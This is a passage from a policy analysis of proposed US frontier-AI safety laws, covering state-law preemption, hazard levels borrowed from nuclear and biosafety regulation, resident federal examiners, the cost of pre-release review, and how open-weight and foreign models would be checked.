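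The main dispute over the package is whether it should replace state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would impose a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models, and that Trahan's office expected the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois to become federal ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the limits on states would make it harmful overall. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

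The rival SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline, would also let states set stricter rules. It combines mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. They have also considered giving federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), and that definition would largely determine how much evidence a developer needed.

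Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so these bills have better prospects in the Congress that starts in January 2027. The bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and in September he suggested that existing powers were adequate. The Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas a final law would include.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

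*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper in circulation by mid-November 2026, borrows more directly from nuclear regulation. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

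This scale is modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. The department bases those categories mainly on how much radioactive material a building contains and what an uncontrolled release could do. The nearest equivalent for AI is an evaluation of what the model can do before safeguards are added. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds already work somewhat like hazard levels, but each company sets its own thresholds. A shared scale would stop two developers from giving similar models different ratings and then choosing different safeguards.

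Plutonium is much easier to measure than uplift, however, and government scientists would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic did over CB-1. The scale would also need a test for the safeguards at each level. If level 3 simply required "strong classifiers", every developer would claim to have them, whereas an examiner could check that a defined team of testers had failed to break the safeguards in 200 hours. The paper leaves those details to the agencies, and six months is very little time to work them out.

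The paper also proposes placing federal examiners inside companies that build the most advanced models, as regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has a similar plan, which would start with government examiners and add accredited private ones only once the market for them is robust enough to resist capture by the industry. In a hypothetical example on ARI's website, a company must get its safety framework approved and published before the examiners arrive, so it can't quietly weaken its promises later.

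Government examiners would not depend on a developer's goodwill for access, but they could still grow too close to its staff. The government would also have to protect examiners from political pressure, which may be harder when officials want the developer's cooperation on military projects.

### Would mandatory checks do more harm than good?

Delaying deployment does harm, especially in cybersecurity, where a model that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders fix them. Software stays exposed for longer while defenders wait, and foreign competitors could catch up in the meantime. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of closed models' current lead.

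But the loss would not grow with each new model. If every release came out 30 days late while the developer kept working on the next one, the lead would shrink by 30 days in total. Resident examiners could shorten that delay by testing safeguards during development. Defenders could also get early access, as the June order allows. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, suggests that any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. For these reasons, a short review of the most capable models seems acceptable, provided that the regulator has enough staff to finish on time.

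Finding qualified staff may be the harder problem. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the most important requirements in one proposal for federal rules depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to develop. If a law required audits before then, companies might hire whoever was available and get certificates that meant little. ARI's plan to begin with government examiners is a sensible response, but those examiners would have to come from the same small group of experts. The June draft would give the federal testing institute $300 million over three years, which could help it recruit more experts.

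Most of the proposals exempt small companies to spare them the expense. The June draft applies its strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue, and the ATOMIC Act uses a $2 billion investment threshold. But training a capable model keeps getting cheaper, and a company that spent $200 million could eventually build one as dangerous as today's best. Thresholds based on computing power have the same weakness. A rule based on measured capability would target dangerous models more accurately, but the developer or the government would first have to test a model to learn whether the rule covered it. A cheap screening test for a wider group of developers, with full evaluation only for models that score highly, would limit the burden.

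Secrecy makes it hard for the public to trust a review. In his Semafor column, Reed acknowledges the critics' point that governments don't approve medicines or cars with secret tests. He replies that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the review is really meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of the June order but a poor one of any scheme that officials use to reassure the public, because a head start for the government doesn't show that a safeguard works. Third Way would use classified information in the decision but make the evaluation as transparent as practicable. At a minimum, regulators could publish the assumed adversary, the hours of testing and the verdict without revealing any test questions.

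The hardest cases are foreign and open-weight models. Most of the developers that matter to Britain are in the United States or China, beyond its legal reach. People familiar with the American review told Politico that it covers only top US products. A Chinese open-weight model could therefore reach American users without being reviewed. The EU can fine any company that puts a model on its market, and it doesn't exempt open-weight models with systemic risk, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

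This weakens the case for rules that apply only to closed models and supports checking open-weight models before release. Attackers will use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, and developers can't add safeguards to an open-weight model after releasing it. Developers would need to provide evidence about the model's capabilities and any safeguards built into its weights, including the results of attempts to undo those safeguards. In October, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard but might not survive further training, a weakness that testing only the released version would not have revealed.
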